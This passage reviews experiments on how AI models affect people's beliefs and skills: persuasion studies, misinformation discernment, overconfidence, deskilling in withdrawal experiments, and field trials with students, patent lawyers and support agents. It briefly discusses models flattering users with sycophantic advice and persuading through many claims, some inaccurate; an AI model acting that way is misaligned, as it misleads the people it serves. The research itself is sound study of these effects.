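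*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The models moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers slowed the AI down for one group and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed, so the AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it gave.

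People in these conversations could hardly tell when the information was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A conversation can therefore change someone's mind considerably without the person weighing the evidence well, even when the new opinion is right.

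Most of the change faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In 2026, the researchers recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Judging new claims

Researchers can tell whether a conversation has made someone a better judge only by testing the person on claims it did not cover. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, using news headlines paired with images, half of them real and half fabricated. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 finished the study and passed its attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same four with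 a chatbot running GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot was adapted from one that Costello and colleagues had used to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on it by 21 points on average. But when people judged new items on their own straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop was on fabricated items. Accuracy on real items did not improve, as it should have if people had simply become more inclined to call everything real.

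The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the plausible range is from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People showed no sign that they had learned to spot fabrications, but this result does not establish that they got worse. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so even the larger decline could have other causes, such as boredom by the third session or harder items in later weeks.

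Participants also had little reason to practise detecting fabrications themselves. Rani and colleagues had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong before the study began, so following its advice was a good strategy, and people who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Participants tended to be better at detecting fabrications on their own when the chatbot asked guiding questions, and worse when it gave away the answer at the start. But the researchers did not assign these styles at random, so people who were already better at detecting fabrications may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions.

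### Confidence and felt understanding

Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A simple way to measure it is to ask people how many of ten questions they think they answered correctly and compare this estimate with their score. Measurement is more complicated when people use a model, because their confidence in the answer they submit can differ from their confidence in their own understanding. A student who copies a correct proof may rightly trust it but greatly overestimate her ability to reproduce it.

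In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a model raised participants' confidence in their submitted answers more than it raised their accuracy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot raised both confidence and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. It also raised confidence on tasks with no correct answer, where nobody can check whether the extra confidence was justified.

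Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied how well people feel they understand a concept after learning about it with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots, all running Llama 4 Maverick, for a single session of 25 to 40 minutes. One was a standard chatbot, one asked users to explain ideas back in their own words, one offered counterarguments, and one gave hints before solutions. Participants spent six to eight minutes learning about a concept, rated how well they understood it, and answered a question about it. A researcher marked the answers.

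Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain ideas back rated theirs at 4.32 and scored 2.36. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group's rating was 91 and its score 63, while the explaining group's were 83 and 79. The explaining group therefore seems much better calibrated.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A rating of 5 for understanding is not a prediction of full marks, so the size of the gap depends on how strictly the researcher marked. Most of the difference between the groups comes from their scores, and chance could explain the differences in scores on this task. On the second task, a logic puzzle about weighing coins, people given hints scored clearly higher than users of the standard chatbot (an effect size of 1.14). But the three special chatbots also offered summaries and quizzes,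 which the standard one lacked and which may have helped. Because every group used a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people would have been less overconfident after reading a textbook.

Overconfidence would matter more if it were greatest among the people least able to catch errors. Riva and colleagues note that in Shao and colleagues' study of freelancers, using AI agents increased trust in them more among less skilled workers than among more skilled ones. They suggest that trust may grow fastest where it is least calibrated, but say this is untested.

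### From one exchange to months of advice

Even the ten-month follow-up measured the remaining effect of short conversations. Regular advice could have a much larger effect or one that is hardly larger. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with a persuasive model once a month for ten months, and each conversation immediately moves them 10 points. The two persuasion studies suggest that about 40% of an effect remains after one month and perhaps 14% after ten. If the share falls linearly between those months and the effects add up, the person will have moved 27 points a month after the last conversation. If each conversation only restores the effect of the one before, they will have moved about 4 points.

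The effects of months of sycophantic advice are equally unclear. People might learn to discount a model's approval, as Conlon and Schwardmann's theory implies, or they might consult it more often and their friends less, as Cheng and colleagues fear. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the model again but did not observe whether they did. Their participants also had only one conversation, with a model whose attitude was fixed. Outside the experiment, someone who dislikes a reply can rephrase the question or start a new chat, so the advice they act on may be more flattering than the model's first answer.

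## Experiments that take the model away

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a conversation's persuasive effect lasted by asking people for their opinions again months later. Researchers who study skills similarly ask how well people can do a task without a model after practicing it with one.

A withdrawal experiment is the most direct way to measure how using a model affects what people can later do without it. Researchers often begin with a short unaided test of everyone's starting ability. They randomly choose which participants get a model, and both groups work through the same practice tasks. The researchers then take the model away, give everyone the same final test without help, and compare the two groups' scores.

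When people score lower without the model than they did with it, the drop mostly reflects how much of the work the model was doing, so it isn't evidence of harm. Even if they score lower than the control group, they may have gained less skill (never-skilling) rather than lost skill they already had (deskilling). This would be the case if both groups improved but the model group practised less.

### Fractions, reading and an exclusion problem

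Liu and colleagues ran three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. The model group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had supplied it with each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The model group skipped 20% of the last three problems and the control group 11%, in addition to the gap in correct answers already described (57% against 74%).

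These figures exclude 49 people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Liu and colleagues set these criteria because they wanted to compare people who could do basic fractions. The criteria removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with the model, since someone who could not do fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. They acknowledge that these uneven exclusions may have inflated the gap.

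As a simplified example, suppose each group starts with 100 people. In each, 75 can do fractions and would solve 80% of the final problems, and 25 cannot and would solve 20%. If using the model doesn't affect how well people do on these problems, the true average in both groups is 65%. In the control group, the rule removes the 25 weaker people, and the remaining people average 80%. In the model group, the 25 weaker people copy enough answers to stay in, so the average is still 65%. The researchers would find a 15-point gap even though using the model hadn't changed anyone's performance on the final problems.

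The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the real experiment. If everyone had worked alone and the rule had removed the same share of both groups, it would also have removed about 44 of the 185 people left in the model group. Keeping those 44 could explain the whole 17-point gap only if they solved about 3% of the final problems. If they solved 30%, it would explain about 11 points and leave about 6 unexplained.

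Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in Experiment 2, which had 667 participants. Everyone attempted three easy fraction problems before anyone used the model, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the model group and 13% of the controls. This time the controls also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared when the model did. The model group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls solved 77%, an effect size of 0.20, down from 0.45 in Experiment 1. The model group skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference was not significant.

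Fairer exclusions may not explain all of the fall in the effect from 0.45 to 0.20. The control group's sidebar was also new, and the plausible ranges for the two effects (0.22 to 0.69 and 0.03 to 0.36) overlap. Experiment 2 still gives the better estimate. The gap in correct answers remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

In both experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. Someone who had worked it out a few minutes earlier was more likely to remember how to solve it than someone who had copied the answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from participants remembering that one problem.

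Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. On those last three, the model group answered 76% correctly and the controls 89%, an effect size of 0.42. The model group also skipped more questions (8% against 1%), where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The experiment had 168 people after exclusions, so its estimate is less precise than Experiment 2's.

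Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment. In the three experiments, the model group's solve rate was 17, 6 and 13 percentage points lower, and its skip rate was 9, 3 and 7 points higher. Even if the model group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, it would still have given more wrong answers.

### Losses in programming and writing

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took an unaided quiz on the concepts they had just used. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the control group 67%, an effect size of 0.74. With so few people, the true effect could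 be much smaller or larger.

The developers with the assistant were not reliably faster, partly because some of them spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to check code written by a model.

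*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) that compared learning from an LLM with learning from a web search. People used one or the other to write gardening advice. Those who used an LLM spent less time on the task, wrote sparser advice and reported learning less deeply. Self-rated learning is weaker evidence of a loss than a quiz score.

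Zhi and colleagues give a reason to distrust such ratings. They asked 393 people to read documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending a choice. People had 10 or 30 minutes, and they could use an LLM for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. With 30 minutes, people who had the LLM from the start wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents than those who started without it, but with 10 minutes, people who had it from the start wrote better essays. Yet people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

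### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Fan and colleagues had 117 university students write essays with ChatGPT or under other conditions. According to Riva and colleagues, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no significant difference to how much students learned about the topic or how well they applied that knowledge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that session records showed ChatGPT users monitoring their own work less, which Fan and colleagues called "metacognitive laziness".

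Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also studied fractions, with 704 adults in the UK. People practised on ten problems and then took a test of six problems with new numbers, which they had been told beforehand would be unaided. The assistant ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only on request. Those who practised with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who practised without a model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

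*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1 raised the quality of the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and by 0.83 among more educated people.

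Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions about the case without the assistant. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The gain among more educated people was 0.07, which was not significant. The experiment found no harm after the assistant was taken away, but it is weak evidence that anyone became better at solving business problems. All three questions were about the case people had just worked on, and the gain came entirely from the question about the cause of the problem, which the assistant may already have answered for them. Cruces and colleagues make the same point and describe the result as "carry over", not learning.

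The best evidence of a gain comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay about it. Some students could use AI, mostly a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, while the others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but students with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching.

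On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5% on average and the others 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. On a surprise test a week later, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, or about four percentage points. If AI access had no lasting effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Cheating complicates the first result. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the immediate test, and excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15. Nobody seems to have broken the rules a week later, so cheating probably doesn't explain the second result, but that result could more easily be due to chance. Students who had been allowed AI also got somewhat higher marks on essays they wrote without it that week, though there is a real possibility that this difference is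 due to chance too.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 24 estimates from 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many experiments in this field test tutoring systems that withhold answers or follow a teacher's plan, so this average is a poor guide to how much people learn when they use an ordinary chatbot as they like.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

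Several of these researchers think the effect depends on whether people ask the model for answers or for help in understanding. In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the model group how they had used the model. About 61% said they mainly got answers, 27% got hints or clarifications, and 12% did not use it. On the final problems, the people who mainly got answers solved 65%, those who got hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%.

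Liu and colleagues assigned access to the model at random, but people chose how to use it, so the experiment can't establish that asking for hints protects people. The 37 people who had access but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls, although both groups had worked alone. The model can hardly have caused this difference. More able or more motivated people probably chose to do without help, though with 37 people chance may also have contributed to the difference. If the people who asked for answers were less able or less motivated to a similar degree, that could explain the whole 12-point gap between them and the controls. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest's three easy problems could not distinguish fairly able people from very able ones.

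The same doubt applies to other comparisons of this kind. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their developers and identified six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for three of these, including one in which developers asked for explanations of the code, and between 24% and 39% for the other three. The model group had only 26 developers, so each average covers a handful of people. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who chose to get AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who chose not to, but slower solvers may have been more likely to want help.

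Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI do their writing received much higher marks on those essays but no longer had an advantage on unaided essays a week later. Students who used AI for explanations kept most of their gain on the tests. However, only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten students, relied on it purely to do the work.

Randomly assigning people to different ways of using a model gives better evidence. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), by a different team, Liu, Guo and colleagues, assigned 900 Chinese-speaking participants, mostly students and early-career workers, to three groups that each wrote an essay on a public policy question. One group had to use the model's text with minimal changes. Another had to submit their own position and outline before they could use the model, then compare its points with theirs and write the final text in their own words. The third had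 no model. Both model groups used Alibaba's Qwen3.5. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay on a different question without help, and raters scored the reasoning on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written each essay.

People told to use the model's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who never had the model, an effect size of 0.28. People who outlined their own position first scored 0.21 points higher than those without the model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The difference between the two ways of using the model was 0.59 points, or 0.45 standard deviations.

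This experiment also excluded people unevenly. The researchers removed 69 people from the group without a model because their essays looked AI-written, a check that made sense only for that group. The result was almost the same when they put those people back, and it held when they statistically estimated missing scores to include all 900 people.

Liu, Guo and colleagues caution that their instructions changed several things at once. The people who outlined first also wrote more themselves, compared more arguments and revised more, so any of these could have helped. Telling people to copy is also an extreme version of normal use. Still, the experiment shows that how people use a model can affect how well they reason without it shortly afterwards. Contractor and Reyes found six other experiments that steered people towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Encouraging people to do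 more of the thinking raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and made no clear difference in the other two.

Maier and colleagues tried a gentler approach that left people free to ask for answers. After each practice problem, some participants saw short feedback on how they had used the assistant (for example, that it had done most of the working), what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. Some participants, with or without this feedback, earned fewer points when they asked for more help, but this penalty did not reliably change requests for answers or test scores.

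When the groups with and without the points scheme are combined, assistant users who received feedback solved about 65% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for those who received none. People who practised without a model solved almost the same share as the feedback group, so the feedback may have prevented a small loss but did not produce a gain over practising alone. Maier and colleagues had predicted that feedback would help and tested only for an improvement. By the usual two-sided standard, the result falls just short of significance.

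The feedback seems to have made people less likely to ask for one answer after another. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people asked for the next answer 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. Over the whole practice session, feedback reduced requests for complete answers by about five percentage points, or less than half a problem per person. So little extra practice is unlikely to have raised test scores by five points on its own. The feedback may also have made people pay more attention to the problems they were already solving, or its true effect on scores may be smaller than five points.

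### Why the results differ

The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who had used a model and people who had not. Negative numbers mean that people who had used a model did worse.

| Experiment | Unaided test | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Fraction problems | Immediately | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Fraction problems | Immediately | −0.20 |
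| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Reading questions | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a programming library | Same session | −0.74 |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues, using the model's text | New essay | 15–20 minutes | −0.28 |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues, outlining first | New essay | 15–20 minutes | about +0.15 (uncertain) |
| Maier and colleagues, plain assistant | Fraction problems | Same session | about −0.09 (not significant) |
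| Cruces and colleagues, less educated people | Questions on the same case | Immediately | +0.17 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Quiz on the topic studied | Same session | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Quiz on the topic studied | One week | +0.21 (uncertain) |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The better of the two fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues found a gap of 6 points, and Maier and colleagues found one of 3 points. The plausible range for the second gap runs from a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.15. That range includes the loss of 0.20 in the first, so both teams may have measured the same small loss. The difference between these results and the gains in the last rows of the table is harder to explain by chance.

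The most promising explanation is that models cause losses when they displace practice. People in Liu and colleagues' experiments could get an answer with one word, and most said they used the model mainly for answers. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people with the plain assistant asked for a complete answer on only 18% of the practice problems. Everyone in that experiment also saw the correct solution after every problem. Liu and colleagues showed it only after a wrong answer, so someone who copied correct answers from GPT-5 would have missed the corrections that the control group learned from.

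Changes since the pretest also fit this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2, the controls did about as well on the final problems as on the pretest, although two of the three final problems were harder than any in the pretest. They had probably improved with practice. People who got answers from the model scored 11 points lower than on the pretest, as one might expect if they met harder problems without having practised, even if they had lost none of their original ability.

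People may also do badly because they have just lost something they were relying on. Riva and colleagues note that a drop right after removal may reflect motivation or adjustment to new conditions. The higher skip rates in two of Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues tried to rule it out in Experiment 2 by taking a sidebar away from the controls too, but losing three solutions they had already read is a much smaller shock than losing an assistant that could give every answer. Maier and colleagues' participants, who knew that the test would be unaided, had a smaller loss. But people who had used the model's text in Liu, Guo and colleagues' experiment still wrote worse essays 15 to 20 minutes later, after answering questionnaires, which counts against this explanation. Shock might explain some of the loss in the fraction experiments, but probably not all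 of the losses in the table.

Effort matters too, though time spent is a poor measure of it. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the unaided questions than those who spent less, even though their replies with the assistant had been about equally good. But people chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may already have been more conscientious. In Liu, Guo and colleagues' experiment, people who used the model's text spent about as long on the first essay as people who wrote without a model (13.1 and 13.3 minutes). Adjusting for time and self-reported effort hardly changed the loss. If effort was responsible, how people used their time mattered more than how long they took.

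Whether a study paid for correct answers does not fully predict its result either. Studies by Contractor and Reyes and by Cruces and colleagues rewarded correct answers and found gains. Liu and colleagues did not reward them and found losses, perhaps because participants saw little reason to keep working on fractions by hand. But Maier and colleagues also paid people regardless of their scores and found no clear loss.

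The kind of task may explain the gains. Contractor and Reyes, and Cruces and colleagues, tested whether people remembered and understood information that a model could explain to them. Liu and colleagues, and Liu, Guo and colleagues, tested whether people could carry out a procedure or build an argument. Reading a good explanation may be enough to learn why carbon capture is expensive, but probably not to get good at dividing fractions. Shen and Tamkin's result fits this explanation less well, because their quiz covered concepts and reading code, and people with the assistant still did worse. But Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn. This difference in purpose may matter as much as the difference in subject. None of these experiments varied only the task or only the purpose.

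Almost all of the teams tested people within minutes, so timing cannot explain why some found losses and others gains. Of the researchers in the table, only Contractor and Reyes tested people again on a later day. Their gain appeared to shrink, although the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The people who did worse after using GPT-5, GPT-4o or Qwen3.5 never took a second test, so nobody knows how long their losses lasted. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui that found a lasting loss among undergraduates, but that trial involved AI-assisted coursework rather than a few minutes of work on fractions.

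## Field experiments in schools and workplaces

In a field experiment, researchers decide which people, such as students or lawyers, get a model in the places where they normally study or work. These people may use a model differently from participants in a half-hour online experiment because they have more at stake in their own work. The online participants have little reason to care whether they can still divide fractions afterwards. Some field experiments last for months, but others involve only a few hours of use.

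### Maths practice with and without hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One randomly chosen group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with a simple instruction to act as a maths tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers.

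Bastani and colleagues report that students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the control group's in practice, but 17% lower on an exam without it. If the control group had averaged 50 out of 100 each time, students with GPT Base would have averaged 74 in practice and 41.5 in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" while practising. Students with GPT Tutor avoided most of the loss.

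This is better evidence for hints than Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, because the hints were randomly assigned. But GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, which may have mattered as much as the hints. If GPT-4 sometimes explained a problem wrongly, that input could have kept students from learning the mistake. Preventing a loss is also a modest achievement, because students end up about where they would have with a textbook.

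The students used these tools for at most six hours, on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum. If the 17% loss affected only those topics and every topic counted equally, a student's semester grade would be about 2.5% lower. Students who used GPT Base for all their practice might lose much more, especially in maths, where later topics build on earlier ones, or they might see their exam results and start using it differently. The experiment's four sessions were too few to tell which would happen.

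### A tutor that did better than a class

Kestin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. Riva and colleagues report that the 194 undergraduate physics students in this trial learned more in less time from a GPT-4 tutor than from an active-learning class, in which students spend much of the lesson working on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The trial covered two lessons, and each student had one with the tutor and the other in class. This crossover design let the researchers compare each student's results under both methods, so differences in ability between students matter much less.

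The tool helped students in one trial and harmed them in the other, but the results don't contradict each other because the trials compared different kinds of tools with different alternatives. Kestin and colleagues based their tutor on the principles of active learning, whereas GPT Base let students ask for the answer. In Turkey, the control group did practice that prepared them for the exam, and GPT Base let students skip that practice. In the physics course, the tutor replaced a lesson, and students had to work through the material either way. Both results fit the idea that models cause learning losses when they replace practice.

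Neither trial shows how much of its result came from the tool and how much from what the tool was compared with. Kestin and colleagues did not test how physics students would have done with an ordinary chatbot, and Bastani and colleagues did not test whether GPT Tutor would have beaten a good lesson. To find out, researchers could randomly assign students on one course to textbook practice, a class, an ordinary chatbot or a purpose-built tutor. They would also need to test students later, because Kestin and colleagues measured learning immediately after each lesson and the tutor's advantage may have faded within weeks. Some of that advantage may also have come from novelty.

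The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a larger trial at Bocconi University, in which 1,053 first-year students had 45 minutes to work on a business case. Access to ChatGPT raised marks by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, or 41% above the control group's average of 2.09. That is close to the 48% gain that GPT Base produced during practice, but it is also a gain in assisted performance, so it is weak evidence of what the students could do afterwards. Training some students in causal reasoning slightly lowered their marks. The Signal suggests that the marking scheme rewarded polished, standard answers, which ChatGPT can easily supply. If so, the marks may be a poor measure of reasoning even when students work alone.

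### Patent lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, combined random assignment, months of use at work and a final test without the model, which studies rarely do. They recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms that draft patents for Google. They randomly assigned 90 of the lawyers to have access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, and 43 to continue without it, according to Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. InFlow could rewrite or insert passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the study, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and its default chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro.

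After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers received notes and drawings for an imaginary invention and drafted part of a patent application. Lawyers with access to InFlow could use it for both drafts. At the end, everyone did a "redlining" task without AI, in which they corrected a patent draft full of errors and commented on its strengths and weaknesses. Typical errors in patents include words such as "must" and "essential", which can unnecessarily narrow the legal protection. Lawyers from a separate firm marked all the work without knowing who had used AI.

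| Task | InFlow available to the AI group? | Lawyers who completed it (control / AI) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, about 10 days | Yes | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Draft, about 90 days | Yes | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Redlining, about 90 days | No | 29 / 62 | 0.32 SD |

The most important result, in the last row, is that lawyers who had the tool for three months then did better without it than lawyers who had never had it. Most of the short laboratory experiments found a loss or no clear difference. But the advantage came from senior lawyers, those with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers in the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain on the unaided task, although they had gained more than seniors when drafting with AI. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*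 (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor described AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only people who already had the basic mental models of the job were able to improve their underlying skills.

The finding about juniors is much weaker than this description suggests, because only 24 of them did the unaided task, 17 from the group with AI access and 7 from the group without. If scores within each group vary by about one standard deviation, a rough calculation shows that the juniors' result could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.9 standard deviations to a gain of 0.9. The seniors' gain of 0.45 is well inside that range, so juniors may have learned as much as seniors did, or lost considerable skill. Statistical adjustments could narrow the range somewhat, but there is little evidence here that juniors and seniors differed.

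In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko report that junior lawyers with AI access had both more strong scores and more weak ones than those without it. This may be because some juniors studied the tool's suggestions while others just accepted them. However, seven people are too few to estimate well how widely juniors' scores would vary without AI.

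An earlier plan for the study, registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was for up to 350 lawyers to redline drafts near the beginning of the trial and again three months later. Researchers could have used the first scores to check whether the seven juniors in the control group happened to be unusually good, but the study that Autor and colleagues completed assessed redlining only at the end. The plan also included a comparison of patents that the lawyers drafted for Google in their ordinary work, which would have been a more realistic test than imaginary inventions.

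The unaided task also limits what the seniors' gain shows, because the flawed draft was itself written by AI, according to Park. Lawyers who had spent three months checking a model's text had practised something very close to the test. Spotting flaws in AI-written drafts is useful to a lawyer who will keep using AI, but it is a different skill from writing a patent alone. Lawyers with access to InFlow could use it for both drafting tasks, so the study doesn't show whether their unaided drafting got better or worse. This matters most for juniors, who usually develop judgment through years of the kind of routine work InFlow was doing for them.

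*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the study. The completion rates were similar with AI (69%) and without it (67%), which is reassuring, though different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors. The trial was registered in advance, and the markers did not know which group each lawyer was in. Both precautions reduce the room for bias.

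### What happened when the system failed

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used data from 2020 and 2021 to study 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, 1,636 of whom got access to an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant used a version of GPT, and its developers trained it partly on the best agents' conversations. Apart from an initial randomised trial with about 50 agents, the company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not. On average, the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

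These results were measured while agents had the assistant, but the system sometimes failed unexpectedly, and agents who were used to its suggestions had to answer customers without them. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of this research, reports that during these failures they still outperformed agents who had never used the system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant had not made the agents less skilled, and that they had learned some of its answers.

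An outage is an unplanned test of how agents work without the model, and its cause usually has nothing to do with any particular agent. Managers don't choose who loses access, and agents can't prepare for it. The agents are also serving real customers after months of using the model, and they don't know they are being tested.

The comparison with agents who never had the assistant is essential because support agents get faster with experience. Suppose an agent resolved 2 issues an hour before she got the assistant, 2.6 with it, and 2.3 during an outage. She seems to have kept half her gain, but if similar agents who never had the assistant also reached 2.3 over the same months, she learned nothing extra by using it. If they reached 2.4, she learned less than she would have without it.

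An outage falls short of a real withdrawal experiment because the company usually decided who had been using the assistant beforehand, even if the outage itself was close to random. Agents who got the assistant early may have differed from those who never got it, or worked in teams that were improving for other reasons. The timing of the outage may not be completely random either. If a system is more likely to fail when it is busy, agents would face an unusual mix of customers during an outage. They might also leave difficult cases until the system came back, which would make them look faster than they were.

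During outages, agents also handle familiar problems. Someone who has sent a suggested solution to fifty customers will probably remember it for the next one, but may not know how to solve a new problem. The gain that remains during outages is therefore good evidence that agents retain what the assistant showed them, but weak evidence that they can apply it to new problems. The gain is also an average, so it could hide losses among the best agents, whose work got slightly worse even while they had the assistant.

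*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. An assistant that diagnosed customers' issues and suggested solutions helped agents respond faster, but it did not reduce customer retrials, the study's objective measure of service quality. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents whose ratings had been lowest, and fell for those whose ratings had been highest. The experiment did not test what agents learned, but an agent who stays fast during an AI outage may likewise be giving quick answers that don't solve the customer's problem.

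### Months of use, with less control

Months of use give people time to form habits, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce, and to learn which of a model's answers to distrust. If the losses Liu and colleagues found in the laboratory built up steadily with use, they should appear after three months of patent drafting or in a support team that had used an assistant for months. Neither study found an average loss on its measure of unaided work. This is some evidence against a rapid, general decline in workers' abilities, but both measures were close to work the AI users had been doing, so neither study rules out losses in other skills.

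Some of these studies also had lower stakes than their settings suggest. The support agents were helping actual customers, but no client would suffer if the lawyers missed an error in an imaginary patent. Although the lawyers received their normal hourly rates for the study tasks, they may have worked less carefully than usual, whether or not they had previously had access to AI.

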